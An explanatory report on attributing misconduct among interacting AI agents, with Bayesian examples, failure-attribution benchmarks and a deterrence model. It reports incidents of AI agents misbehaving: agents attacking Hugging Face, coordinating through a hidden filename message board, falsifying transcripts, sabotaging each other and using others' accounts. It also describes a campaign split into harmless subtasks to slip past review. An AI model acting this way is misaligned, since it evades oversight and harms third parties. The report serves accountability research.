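# Attribution errors and collective punishment among interacting AI agents

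## Punishment among AI agents and the ways it can blame wrongly

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Agents with different owners increasingly share resources such as online marketplaces, codebases and computing budgets. If one agent gains by harming others, an agent it harmed, an agent with no stake in the matter, or the platform they all run on may punish it. The punisher must first work out which agent was responsible. This is often harder with AI agents than with people or firms, because many copies of one program can run at once, several can act through a single account, and a copy may exist for only a few minutes.

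In this report, a defection is an act that breaks a rule or an expectation of cooperation, benefiting the agent that does it and leaving others worse off. A sanction is any penalty that somebody imposes for a supposed defection. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and for whom it acts. Attribution is the judgement that a particular agent, or its operator, committed a particular act.

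### How agents come to share an environment

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The language model plans a step in text, and the surrounding software carries it out through tools such as a web browser or a file system. The software then returns the result to the model, which plans again. An operator sets the goal, but much of what the agent does is decided only while the loop is running, so an agent can commit an offence that its operator neither ordered nor knew about.

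Agents often interact without anyone planning it. Few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting their agents to one another, but agents working for different employees still encountered each other through shared documents, calendars and code. Beyond a single company, contributors to open-source projects send coding agents to work in parallel on the same codebase, and sellers' pricing agents react to one another's prices on a marketplace. On the open web, an agent may deal with another agent whose operator it cannot identify.

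Who can punish depends largely on the setting. A company that runs every agent in a system can switch any of them off. A marketplace can suspend an agent under terms that all the participants accepted. The open web has no such authority, so a cheated agent can do little beyond refusing to deal with the cheater again and perhaps warning others.

### What a sanction can be

The bluntest sanction is for the operator or platform to shut the agent down or suspend it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a marketplace that automatically suspends pricing agents when their prices start to rise in step. A narrower sanction lets the agent keep running but blocks it from a particular site, tool or account. Other agents can refuse to deal with it, or a reputation system can lower its rating so that future partners see the record. The harmed agent can also retaliate by damaging the offender directly.

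Retaliation is punishment by the victim, whereas third-party enforcement is punishment by agents or institutions that were not harmed themselves. Most sanctions imposed by platforms are third-party enforcement.

It is less obvious how these sanctions hurt an agent. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and legal liability do not deter a program with a transient identity. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as entering the market "with no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". A sanction can still stop the agent from doing more harm, cost the operator enough that the operator fixes or replaces the agent, or affect the agent's planning if a bad rating stands in the way of its goal. The last two fail if the agent can come back under a new name.

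### Three errors

A false alarm occurs when an enforcer records an offence that did not happen. In an Anthropic experiment, agents with conflicting instructions quickly mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other. Automated enforcement against human users can also raise false alarms. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google suspended a developer's account while he was trying to use Antigravity, its AI coding tool. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part", blamed its anti-hijacking systems, and said that AI use had nothing to do with it. This false alarm concerned a person's account rather than an agent's conduct, but an agent working through that account would also have lost access.

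A missed detection is an offence that nobody noticed. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how OpenAI's agents, during cybersecurity tests, used filenames in a compromised internal software repository as a hidden message board. They coordinated through it during an attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it, and the agents eventually set it up again. OpenAI had intentionally disabled its monitoring for these tests, so the episode is poor evidence of how often a working monitor would fail, but it does show that an offender can suffer a setback even when nobody has noticed an offence.

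Misidentification means blaming a real offence on the wrong agent. The best-known possible case is still disputed. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues set out the accusation for Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. They registered new, unpublicised domains, barred all automated visitors, and then asked Perplexity, an AI answer engine, about the contents, which it described in detail. They concluded that Perplexity was sending 3 to 6 million requests a day disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, in addition to 20 to 25 million openly declared ones. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

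In a reply that Daring Fireball (2025) reprinted, Perplexity said Cloudflare had "fundamentally misattributed" requests from BrowserBase, a browser service that many customers can rent. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes the company as saying that it accounted for fewer than 45,000 BrowserBase requests a day. The test with the new domains is decent evidence that Perplexity obtained pages it should not have had, but much weaker evidence about who sent each of several million requests elsewhere. Cloudflare inferred those senders from network signals and machine learning, so both sides could be partly right.

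Misidentifying an offender means that an innocent agent is punished and the guilty one carries on. Some of these errors are deliberate. A false report accuses an agent that did not offend to an enforcement system. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of agents in which a cheating host turned 55 false reports into sanctions on innocent agents. A false flag is an offence disguised so that somebody else is blamed.

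### What "who did it" can mean

Even a correct answer to the question can be given at several levels.

| Layer | What it is | What a sanction there reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running session of an agent, with its own history | That session only |
| Account | The login or key through which the agent acts | Every agent that uses the login |
| Model | The trained AI system behind the agent | Every agent built on it, whoever deploys it |
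| Operator | The person or organisation the agent acts for | All of that operator's agents |
| Developer | The company that made the model | All its models and whatever runs on them |

The layers do not nest neatly. One operator may use several models, and one model usually serves a great many operators.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, define an instance roughly as a chat session with one user and one history of interaction. They note that instances of the same model can behave quite differently because users give them different instructions, an attacker has hijacked one, or one has malfunctioned. Current identifiers mostly don't distinguish between instances. A user account separates one user's activity from another's but groups together everything that a single user runs. The access keys that programs present to online services usually identify a user or a device,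 and only within one service. A program can state the name of its model, but any attacker could copy that name.

Agents also create other agents. Someone who asks one instance to run a persuasion campaign may end up with hundreds of sub-agents, each writing to a different person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) observes that the standard tokens users issue to let software act for them cannot link such sub-agents to the agent that made them. Agents can also use each other's accounts. Anderson mentions that during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub that other agents had opened. An investigator who relied on the account name alone would have blamed the wrong instance.

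*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests unique identifiers that tie an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described such schemes as too new for anyone to know whether they would work at scale. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues thought the technology for tying an agent to a responsible owner was mature within a single organisation but largely not on the open web.

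Where a sanction should fall depends partly on where the fault lies. If the model is flawed, every copy has the flaw, and withdrawing the model is the accurate response. If an attacker hijacked one session, the other sessions are not at fault. In either case, sanctioning the operator is more convenient. An enforcer can shut down a single instance, but the operator can start another in seconds, whereas operators are harder to replace and there are fewer of them to track. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. Banning one of those people over one agent's conduct would remove, on average, 87 other agents.

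Restrictions on a whole AI product already affect ordinary users. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes someone who had used Muse for several weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale on eBay, until the agent reported that the site had blocked it. eBay's rules forbid agents that place orders without human review, but this person was using Muse to compile a list. eBay did not present the restriction as a punishment, but a punishment applied to a whole product would affect that user in the same way. Google says its own penalties are narrower, and that a user who misuses one of its AI tools gets a warning first and then loses access only to that tool.

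### Punishing a group on purpose and by default

Collective punishment means punishing a whole group for what one or some of its members did, or are thought to have done. It can arise in two quite different ways.

An enforcer may choose collective punishment even when it knows which agent is at fault. For example, a platform could suspend all of an operator's agents after one of them cheats, so that the operator supervises the rest or the agents monitor each other. In other cases, the enforcer may have no way to punish only the culprit. Suppose that six agents share one service account and one of them uses it to delete a rival's files. Revoking the account stops all six, and the enforcer may never learn which one deleted the files.

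Unintended and deliberate group punishment look identical to those punished. They can be told apart by whether the enforcer would still sanction the whole group if it knew who was responsible. Better logs and identifiers will largely fix the problem if it would not, but they will change nothing if the stance is deliberate. A deliberate policy has to be judged on whether it deters enough to justify the harm to the innocent. Operators have some control over the unintended kind. Cloudflare asks them to run separate bots for separate activities, so that a website can block one without blocking the rest.

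Some cases fit neither description. Reid and colleagues note that some harms emerge from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step by anyone. Only the participants together can be said to have caused such a harm, so a more thorough search will not find a single guilty agent.

### Two games and a reputation

Game theorists study cooperation with simplified games, and two of them are enough for most of what follows.

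In the donation game, a player can give up c points to give another player b points, where b is greater than c. Suppose c is 1 and b is 3, and two agents each decide whether to help the other. If both help, each ends up with 3 − 1 = 2. If neither does, both get 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. Whatever the other agent does, an agent scores 1 point more by refusing, so two agents that meet once and care only about their own score will both refuse, and each will get 0 instead of 2.

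Repetition changes this because an agent can punish a defection by refusing to help in later rounds. Suppose the two meet again after each round with probability w, and each helps until the other refuses, then never helps again. An agent that always helps earns b − c per round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − w). One that defects at the start earns b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when w is at least c/b, which here means a one-in-three chance of meeting again. The calculation assumes that both agents see correctly what the other did. If one mistakes help for refusal, cooperation ends permanently even though neither defected.

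The public goods game has more players. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which is multiplied by some factor and shared equally. Suppose five agents have 10 credits each and the pot triples. If all contribute everything, each receives 30. If one keeps its 10 credits while the rest contribute everything, the pot grows to 120 and everyone receives 24, so the defector ends up with 34. Each credit contributed returns 3 to the group but only 0.6 to the agent that contributed it. This game is closer to most shared environments than a two-player game is, and it makes attribution harder because an agent that sees only its share of the pot can tell that somebody held back but can't tell which agent it was.

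A shared resource creates the same temptation in reverse, since each agent gains by taking from it and all of them bear the loss. Anthropic had agents manage work queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded the system with programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

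Reputation matters when the same two agents seldom meet twice. Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one, so an agent that defects against one partner loses the help of others. An assessment rule determines whether each act earns a good or bad reputation. The simplest rule marks every refusal as bad, so an agent that refuses to help a known defector also gets a bad reputation. A more forgiving rule does not change the refuser's reputation if the agent it refused already had a bad one, but the observer then has to know both agents' reputations. Under private assessment, each observer keeps its own opinion of every agent, so observers can disagree about whether a refusal was justified or a defection. Theorists also ask whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can outperform it once it is common.

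### Five agents and an unreliable detector

The calculations use an example in which five agents, A to E, share a pool of credits for an online service. The pool refills once a day. Reid and colleagues use such a pool to show how a shared resource fails. Each agent gains by drawing on it freely, so the credits run out early and work stalls for all the agents, even those that used little. Here, an agent commits an offence when it takes more than its agreed share.

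A detector monitors the pool and detects 80% of offences. It attributes a detected offence to the right agent 60% of the time and to each of the other four agents 10% of the time. These figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose that A commits 100 offences. On average, the detector misses 20 and detects 80. It correctly attributes 48 of those 80 to A and wrongly attributes the other 32 to B, C, D and E, 8 each. An enforcer that punished whichever agent the detector identified would leave A unpunished for 52 of the 100 offences, even though the detector misses only 20. This basic version has no false alarms, so the detector identifies nobody when nobody overdraws the pool.

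## Finding out which agent did it

When the detector in the five-agent example names A, the enforcer still needs to know how likely A is to be guilty. That depends on the detector's accuracy and, heavily, on how much reason the enforcer already had to suspect A.

### From a finding to a probability

Using Bayes' rule, the enforcer multiplies two probabilities for each of the five agents: the probability, before the finding, that this agent was the offender, and the probability that the detector would name A if this agent were the offender. A's probability of guilt is then A's product divided by the sum of all five products.

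Suppose the enforcer initially suspects all five agents equally, at 0.2 each. A's product is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Each of the other four has a product of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 0.08 together. The probability that A is guilty is therefore 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 0.6.

This happens to equal the detector's accuracy, which makes the two easy to confuse. Suppose instead that A commits only 5% of offences and that B, C, D and E commit the rest in equal numbers. A's product is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and the others' products add up to 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The total is 0.125, so a finding against A is right only 24% of the time. A is still the most likely offender, since each of the others has a 19% chance of being responsible. But an enforcer that punished A on every such finding would punish an innocent agent about three times in four.

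The calculation is quicker with odds. The detector is six times as likely to name A if A did it as if any other particular agent did, so a finding against A multiplies the odds of A's guilt by six. If all five agents are equally suspect, odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4. If A commits 5% of offences, odds of 5 to 95 become 30 to 95. A second detector of the same accuracy that also names A multiplies the odds by six again, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. The probability that A is guilty then rises to 90% if the agents were equally suspect, and to 65% if A commits 5% of offences. If both detectors read the same faulty log, the second finding may add nothing.

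So far, every finding has followed a real offence. Suppose a fifth of findings are false alarms, each naming one of the five agents at random. If all five are equally suspected, then after a finding against A there is a 48% chance that A offended, a 32% chance that another agent did and a 20% chance that nobody did.

An enforcer can base its starting suspicions on which agents had access to the pool, what each stood to gain and how each has behaved before. Using past behaviour is risky if the record consists of the detector's own findings. In the case where A commits 5% of offences, it receives 12.5% of the findings, because the detector also blames it for a tenth of the other agents' offences. An enforcer that took 12.5% to be A's true share of offences would put the probability that the next finding against A is correct at 46%, almost double the correct figure. If the enforcer knows the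 detector's error rates, it can correct for this. Here an agent's share of findings is 10% plus half its true share of offences, so 12.5% of findings implies 5% of offences. If it doesn't know the error rates, it can't make the correction, and each false finding will make an honest agent that the detector tends to blame look more suspicious.

### How often automated methods name the right agent

Research on failure attribution provides the closest available measure of a real detector's accuracy. In these tests, several agents fail at a shared task, and an automated method, usually built on a language model, reads the log to identify which agent was responsible and at which step. In most of them, the method has to find the "decisive error", the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

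Who&When, the first benchmark of this kind, appeared in May 2025. It contains 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human experts marked the responsible agent and step in each log. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

Part of the difficulty was that the logs were incomplete. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. They judged that in at least 21% of its cases a developer could not reliably find the fault from such a log, so they collected 220 failures with complete traces. An AI investigator that could search these traces named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. When the researchers withheld the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and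 17%. When they let the investigator rerun the system from a suspect step to see whether a change there altered the outcome, step accuracy rose to 33.3% but agent accuracy hardly changed. The investigator knew the correct answer to the task in all these tests. Without it, agent accuracy on the full traces was 59.1%.

In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) compared eight methods on 1,228 failed runs, without giving any of them the correct answers. All eight used the same model, so the differences came from the methods. The researchers' own method had the best averages, at 66.8% for identifying the agent and 57.6% for identifying the step. It first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent used that information properly. In one log, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misread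 this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. The check is meant to identify the agent that misread the result as the source of the error, rather than the program or any agent that only passed the error on.

| Test | Kind of failure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best method in 2025 | Natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces, correct answer known | Natural | 65.9% | 30.3% |
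| Guo and colleagues, hand-built systems from Who&When | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, automatically built systems from Who&When | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, Magentic-One runs from Who&When Pro | Inserted | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The highest figures come from errors that researchers deliberately inserted. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to the first benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then introducing an error. The right answer is therefore known, but an error inserted into a run that was going well may be unusually easy to spot. Inserting it can also leave traces in the log. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs that Guo and colleagues used, one log field revealed the inserted step, and they deleted that field before testing. Logs from hand-built systems, where nobody planted the error,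 are probably a better guide to what an enforcer would face.

Those logs are also longer, and accuracy drops with length. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, tested their method with six language models. On average, it found the right step 44.8% of the time in logs of about nine steps, but only 20.7% of the time in logs of about 52. In October 2026, Liao, Zhai and colleagues, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reported step accuracy 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points above the previous best on the two halves of Who&When. Their method traces how an error spreads from step to step before selecting likely sources of the failure.

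Better detectors help less than one might expect when the suspect seldom offends. In the five-agent example, raising the detector's accuracy to Guo and colleagues' average of 66.8%, with its errors still spread evenly, would increase the share of findings against A that are correct from 24% to about 30% when A commits 5% of offences.

Real errors may not be spread evenly either. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, an AI judge that investigates why coding agents failed. The best version, which could run code, agreed with human judges almost as well as the humans agreed with each other (0.833 against 0.929, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Weaker versions tended to blame defects in the task for failures that were the agent's fault. An overall accuracy figure would not show whether a judge tends to clear guilty agents, as these versions did, or to blame innocent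 ones.

### What counts as the right answer

Human experts often disagree about where a run went wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, the answer depended on whether the agents should have searched the web first or could reasonably have started by writing code. When the researchers asked a language model the same question several times, its varied answers often matched those of different experts. They conclude that models scored low in earlier tests more because the benchmarks accept only one answer than because of any weakness in the models.

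Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed more often. Before any discussion, their agreement on a similar scale was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Both teams drew on some of the same systems and tasks, so the instructions may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues had a rule for assigning responsibility, whereas In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance on what a correct approach would look like. Writing down in advance what each agent is responsible for would probably help an enforcer's judges agree.

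Chen and colleagues' rule would not suit every enforcer. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, the rule assigns the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. That is sensible for a developer deciding what to repair, but an enforcer who used the rule to decide punishment would punish the checker and clear the agent that invented the fact.

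None of the agents in these tests was trying to escape blame, but an offender may hide what it did, alter the record or make another agent look guilty. The accuracy figures don't directly measure such cases and are probably too high for them. Wang and colleagues offer their method as a diagnostic aid rather than "an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability".

Causing a failure is also different from breaking a rule. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) treats the two separately, since the records may be enough to identify the agent that caused a failure but not to determine whether any violation took place. Its diagnoses therefore have three possible outcomes: the records support a violation, rule it out or leave it unknown. Violations can also occur in runs that succeed, as when an agent overdraws the credit pool but still completes its own task. A benchmark of failed runs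 will not contain these violations.

### Asking the agents

An enforcer could also ask the agents themselves. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studied how language-model agents divide responsibility with a partner. The researchers paired 800 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B, in a foraging game. Each agent chose a location on a scale from safe and poor to dangerous and rich, and the pair foraged at the midpoint. After each of 60 rounds, each agent divided the credit for a harvest, or the blame for a predator attack, between itself and its partner. The researchers compared the agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

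People and agents both claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, but agents were less self-serving, with a gap of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.081 for people. However, people who had made more dangerous choices than their partner took more of the responsibility, especially after a loss. In agents, this link between choice and responsibility was weaker after a loss than after a success, so their answers reflected their own choices least when an investigator would be asking.

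Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such self-reports for oversight. They tested only one model, assigned its attitudes to risk, and did not penalize agents for accepting blame. An agent that expected a sanction would have more reason to blame its partner.

### Evidence from cyber attacks

Investigators of cyber attacks have long had to identify opponents who hide. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, 2015) divides this work into three levels. Technical evidence shows how the attack happened, through traces such as malicious code, network addresses and stolen logins. Operational evidence concerns the attack as a whole, including its targets, timing and the resources it required. At the strategic level, investigators ask who was responsible and what they wanted. Rid and Buchanan see attribution as reducing uncertainty on all three levels, and they reject the idea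 that a case is either solvable or not.

Strategic evidence, such as the timing of an attack, can mislead investigators who consider it before the technical evidence. In February 1998, intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic had passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, led instead to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old in Israel. There is no sign that they had tried to frame Iraq. The timing had already made officials suspicious of Iraq, so they read an ambiguous technical clue as support. The network route showed only where the traffic had passed, and many attackers besides Iraq could have used it. Network routes are weak evidence for the same reason when AI agents work through rented browsers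 or other people's servers.

### Tracing the attack on Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the company was able to work out what had happened but not whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This let it reconstruct the timeline, establish which logins the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, and it informed the police. It did not know which model was behind the agents or who was running them.

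Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

OpenAI, meanwhile, did not know that its agents had attacked anyone. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's test systems, but nothing linked it to the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.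 In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July. According to The Record's article *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, this was five days after Hugging Face had disclosed an attack by an unknown party.

Each of these matches would have been weaker evidence alone. Several attackers can hold the same stolen credential, and the login for the outside account had been publicly exposed, so other people could have used it. All three matches together are much harder to explain if two separate groups were involved. But the companies connected the evidence only when they compared records, which OpenAI had volunteered to do. An operator that expected a heavy penalty might have been slower to offer.

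Those matches identified the operator, but identifying the models required OpenAI's internal records. These pointed mainly to an unreleased research model, while agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role. Identifying individual agents was harder still. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI as outside investigators. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the hidden message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. Their data also left out some of the activity.

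Names did not reliably identify agents, because the agents chose their own. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on a later visit that it referred to an agent. Two agents used the name with different endings, and both had the same task. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale.

Even a complete list of who did what would have left responsibility unclear, because the agent that carried out an action was often not the one that had thought of it. One agent, a coordinator, sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to the coordinator.

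OpenAI could respond without settling any of this. Within about a week it had shut down everything that used the research model or related models. Sanctioning only the agents at fault would have required much better evidence.

### Copies, shared accounts and joint offences

If agents A and B run the same model with the same instructions, any habit of the offender's is equally strong evidence against both. If an investigator can use the offender's way of working to rule out C, D and E, then A and B each have a 50% chance of being the offender, and more evidence about style won't change that. Telling them apart requires a different kind of evidence, such as a record of which session sent the request.

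Copies also undermine the earlier calculations' assumption that exactly one agent is guilty, which is why evidence against A helped to clear B. Anderson infers from the Hugging Face attack that when one copy misbehaves in a given situation, others in the same situation are likely to do the same. Proof that A overdrew the pool might then be a reason to investigate B more closely.

Logs from a shared account make attribution seem more certain than it is. If six agents use the account, even a perfect log of its activity leaves each agent with a one-in-six chance of being the culprit, unless other evidence distinguishes them.

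The calculation also assumes that somebody is guilty. Suppose the pool holds 100 credits and the platform has mistakenly promised 25 to each of the five agents. If all five use what they were promised, the pool runs out although nobody has broken the rules. A calculation limited to five suspects would still give them probabilities of guilt that add up to 100%. To avoid this, the enforcer has to consider every combination of offenders, including none, which raises the number of possibilities from five to 32.

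*POIROT* (2026) introduces BLAME, a benchmark for identifying which agents were at fault. Its cases come from two multi-agent systems, one for clinical rehabilitation and one for trading, into which the researchers inserted faults. A method scores only if it correctly determines whether each agent was at fault. This is a stricter test than naming one culprit, and closer to what an enforcer needs when agents may have acted together.

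Sometimes an offence can't be seen in any single agent's record. Anderson describes how GTG-1002, a hacking group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and then gave them to separate Claude sub-agents. An investigator who read only one sub-agent's log might have found nothing wrong. The people running the campaign were the culprits, but only someone who read the logs together could have seen what they were doing.

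### What identifiers and signed logs can settle

Many of these problems come from poor records, which agent identifiers and signed logs are meant to improve. An agent or platform signs each log entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If each entry also includes a short code computed from the previous entry's contents (a digest), editing or deleting an earlier entry creates a mismatch. An enforcer can then establish which key signed an entry, the order of the entries and whether anyone has changed them since.

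A signature on a log entry can't establish who controlled the key. An attacker may have stolen it, or several agents may share it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used logins belonging to other people. An agent can also sign a false account of its own actions. It is safer for the service that receives a request to keep the log, because the agent then can't write it, but that service can record only the actions that involve it.

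Good logs may be most useful for clearing the innocent. An offender has reason to avoid identifying itself, but honest agents can use logs to show what they did. Suppose that complete logs, kept by the platform, prove that B, C and D stayed within their shares. If the detector then names A, the only other possible offender is E. If all five agents were equally suspect beforehand, clearing those three raises A's probability of guilt from 60% to 86%. If A instead commits 5% of offences, the probability rises from 24% to only 56%.

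Finding the responsible agent involves a considerable loss of privacy, because the most revealing parts of a log are also among the most useful. When Chen and colleagues removed only the inputs from their traces, their investigator's accuracy fell from 66% to 56% in identifying the agent and from 30% to 19% in identifying the step. Those inputs include the user's instructions and the messages that agents send each other, which in ordinary use could contain medical questions or business plans. An agent that shows the same permanent identifier everywhere also lets the sites it visits combine their records into a profile of the person it works for.

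An enforcer can reduce both drawbacks. An agent could use a different identifier on each site, while the body that issues the identifiers keeps the link to the operator and reveals it only after a documented offence. The operator could keep the full log and give the platform only the digests, which disclose almost nothing and let the platform detect any later change. These arrangements work only if the issuer guards the links and the operator hands over the log when the enforcer asks, even though the operator may be the one under suspicion. Deleting records after a set time also protects users, but it destroys evidence of any offence discovered later.

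## How sure an enforcer should be before it punishes

In the five-agent example, A can be 60% likely to be guilty after a finding against it, or only 24%. The enforcer still has to decide whether either probability is high enough to justify a sanction. With a lower standard of proof, the enforcer punishes more innocent agents but lets fewer offenders go. The standard also affects how often agents offend, since an agent that knows the standard can weigh the risk of punishment before acting.

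*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses a game-theoretic model to analyse how sure an enforcer should be before it punishes. The paper focuses on cyberattacks between countries, but its model applies to any enforcer with several suspects and unreliable evidence.

### The standard of proof

The model has n agents that might attack and one defender, which is both the victim and the enforcer. With probability γ, one randomly chosen agent gets an opportunity to attack. It knows what it would gain, x, and decides whether to attack. Its loss if punished is set to 1, so x is its gain relative to that loss.

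The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence about what happened. If the signal is "business as usual", the defender punishes nobody. An attack that produces this signal is a missed detection. Every other signal suggests an attack, but it may be a false alarm or point to the wrong agent.

If the defender punishes a guilty agent, it gains y, for instance because it has stopped an attack in progress. If it punishes an innocent one, it gets y − 1, which is a loss because y is less than 1. Suppose that, given the signal, agent i is guilty with probability g. The expected gain from punishing i is then y − (1 − g), because the defender gets y either way and loses 1 with probability 1 − g. The defender should punish i if g exceeds 1 − y, so 1 − y is its standard of proof.

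Payoffs are scaled so that the difference to the defender between punishing a guilty agent and punishing an innocent one is 1. Suppose a platform gains 3 credits by pausing a guilty agent for an hour and loses 2 by pausing an innocent one. The difference is 5, so y is 3/5 and the platform should act once it is 40% sure the agent is guilty. If a permanent ban gains the platform 6 credits when correct and loses it 54 when mistaken, y is 0.1 and the platform should be 90% sure. The same enforcer can therefore need a different standard for each sanction.

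To find g, the defender needs three things for each signal. One is pᵢ, the probability that agent i attacks when it has the opportunity. The others are πᵢ, the probability of this signal if i attacked, and π₀, the probability of the same signal if nobody did. Each agent gets the opportunity with probability γ/n, so i attacks with probability γpᵢ/n. Bayes' rule then gives:

g = γpᵢπᵢ / [nπ₀ + γ Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼ − π₀)]

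The top line represents an attack by i that produces the signal. The bottom line adds up every way the signal could arise across all n agents, including false alarms.

The formula depends on how often the agents attack, which depends on how the defender responds. An agent gains x by attacking but may be punished for it, and it may also be punished by mistake if it holds back. It therefore attacks if x is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its probability of punishment, so a defender that punished an agent every day, whatever the evidence, would not deter it.

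### How one aggressive agent shelters the others

Suppose there are two agents, A and B (n = 2), and one of them always has an opportunity to attack (γ = 1). A signal pointing to A appears with probability 0.6 if A attacked, 0.2 if B did and 0.05 if nobody did.

If each agent attacks 20% of the time when it can, A attacks in 10% of rounds, B attacks in 10%, and nobody attacks in the other 80%. In any round, the probability of a signal caused by A's attack is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, the probability of one caused by B's attack is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. These add up to 0.12, so when there is a signal, A is guilty with probability 0.06/0.12, or 0.50. Now suppose B starts attacking 60% of the time when it can, while A stays at 20%.

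| Explanation of the signal | Chance of the signal | Probability if B attacks 20% of the time | Probability if B attacks 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attacked | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B attacked | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Nobody attacked | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

A defender with y = 0.55 needs to be more than 45% sure before it punishes. It punishes A in the first case and nobody in the second, although A's behaviour and the evidence against A are the same in both.

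Suppose the defender punishes A only after this signal. In the first case, attacking raises A's risk of punishment from 5% to 60%, so A attacks only if its gain is above 0.55. In the second, A runs no risk and attacks for any gain. B's aggression makes attacking safer for A, because much of the suspicion now falls on B. It also gives other agents a reason to disguise their attacks as B's. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga gives the example of the United States coming to expect attacks from Russia, which makes it safer for China or even France to attack.

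B's attacks protect A from punishment only up to a point, because A becomes more suspect as it attacks more often. If B attacks 60% of the time, the probability of A's guilt is back at 45% once A attacks about 24% of the time, and beyond that the defender would start punishing A again.

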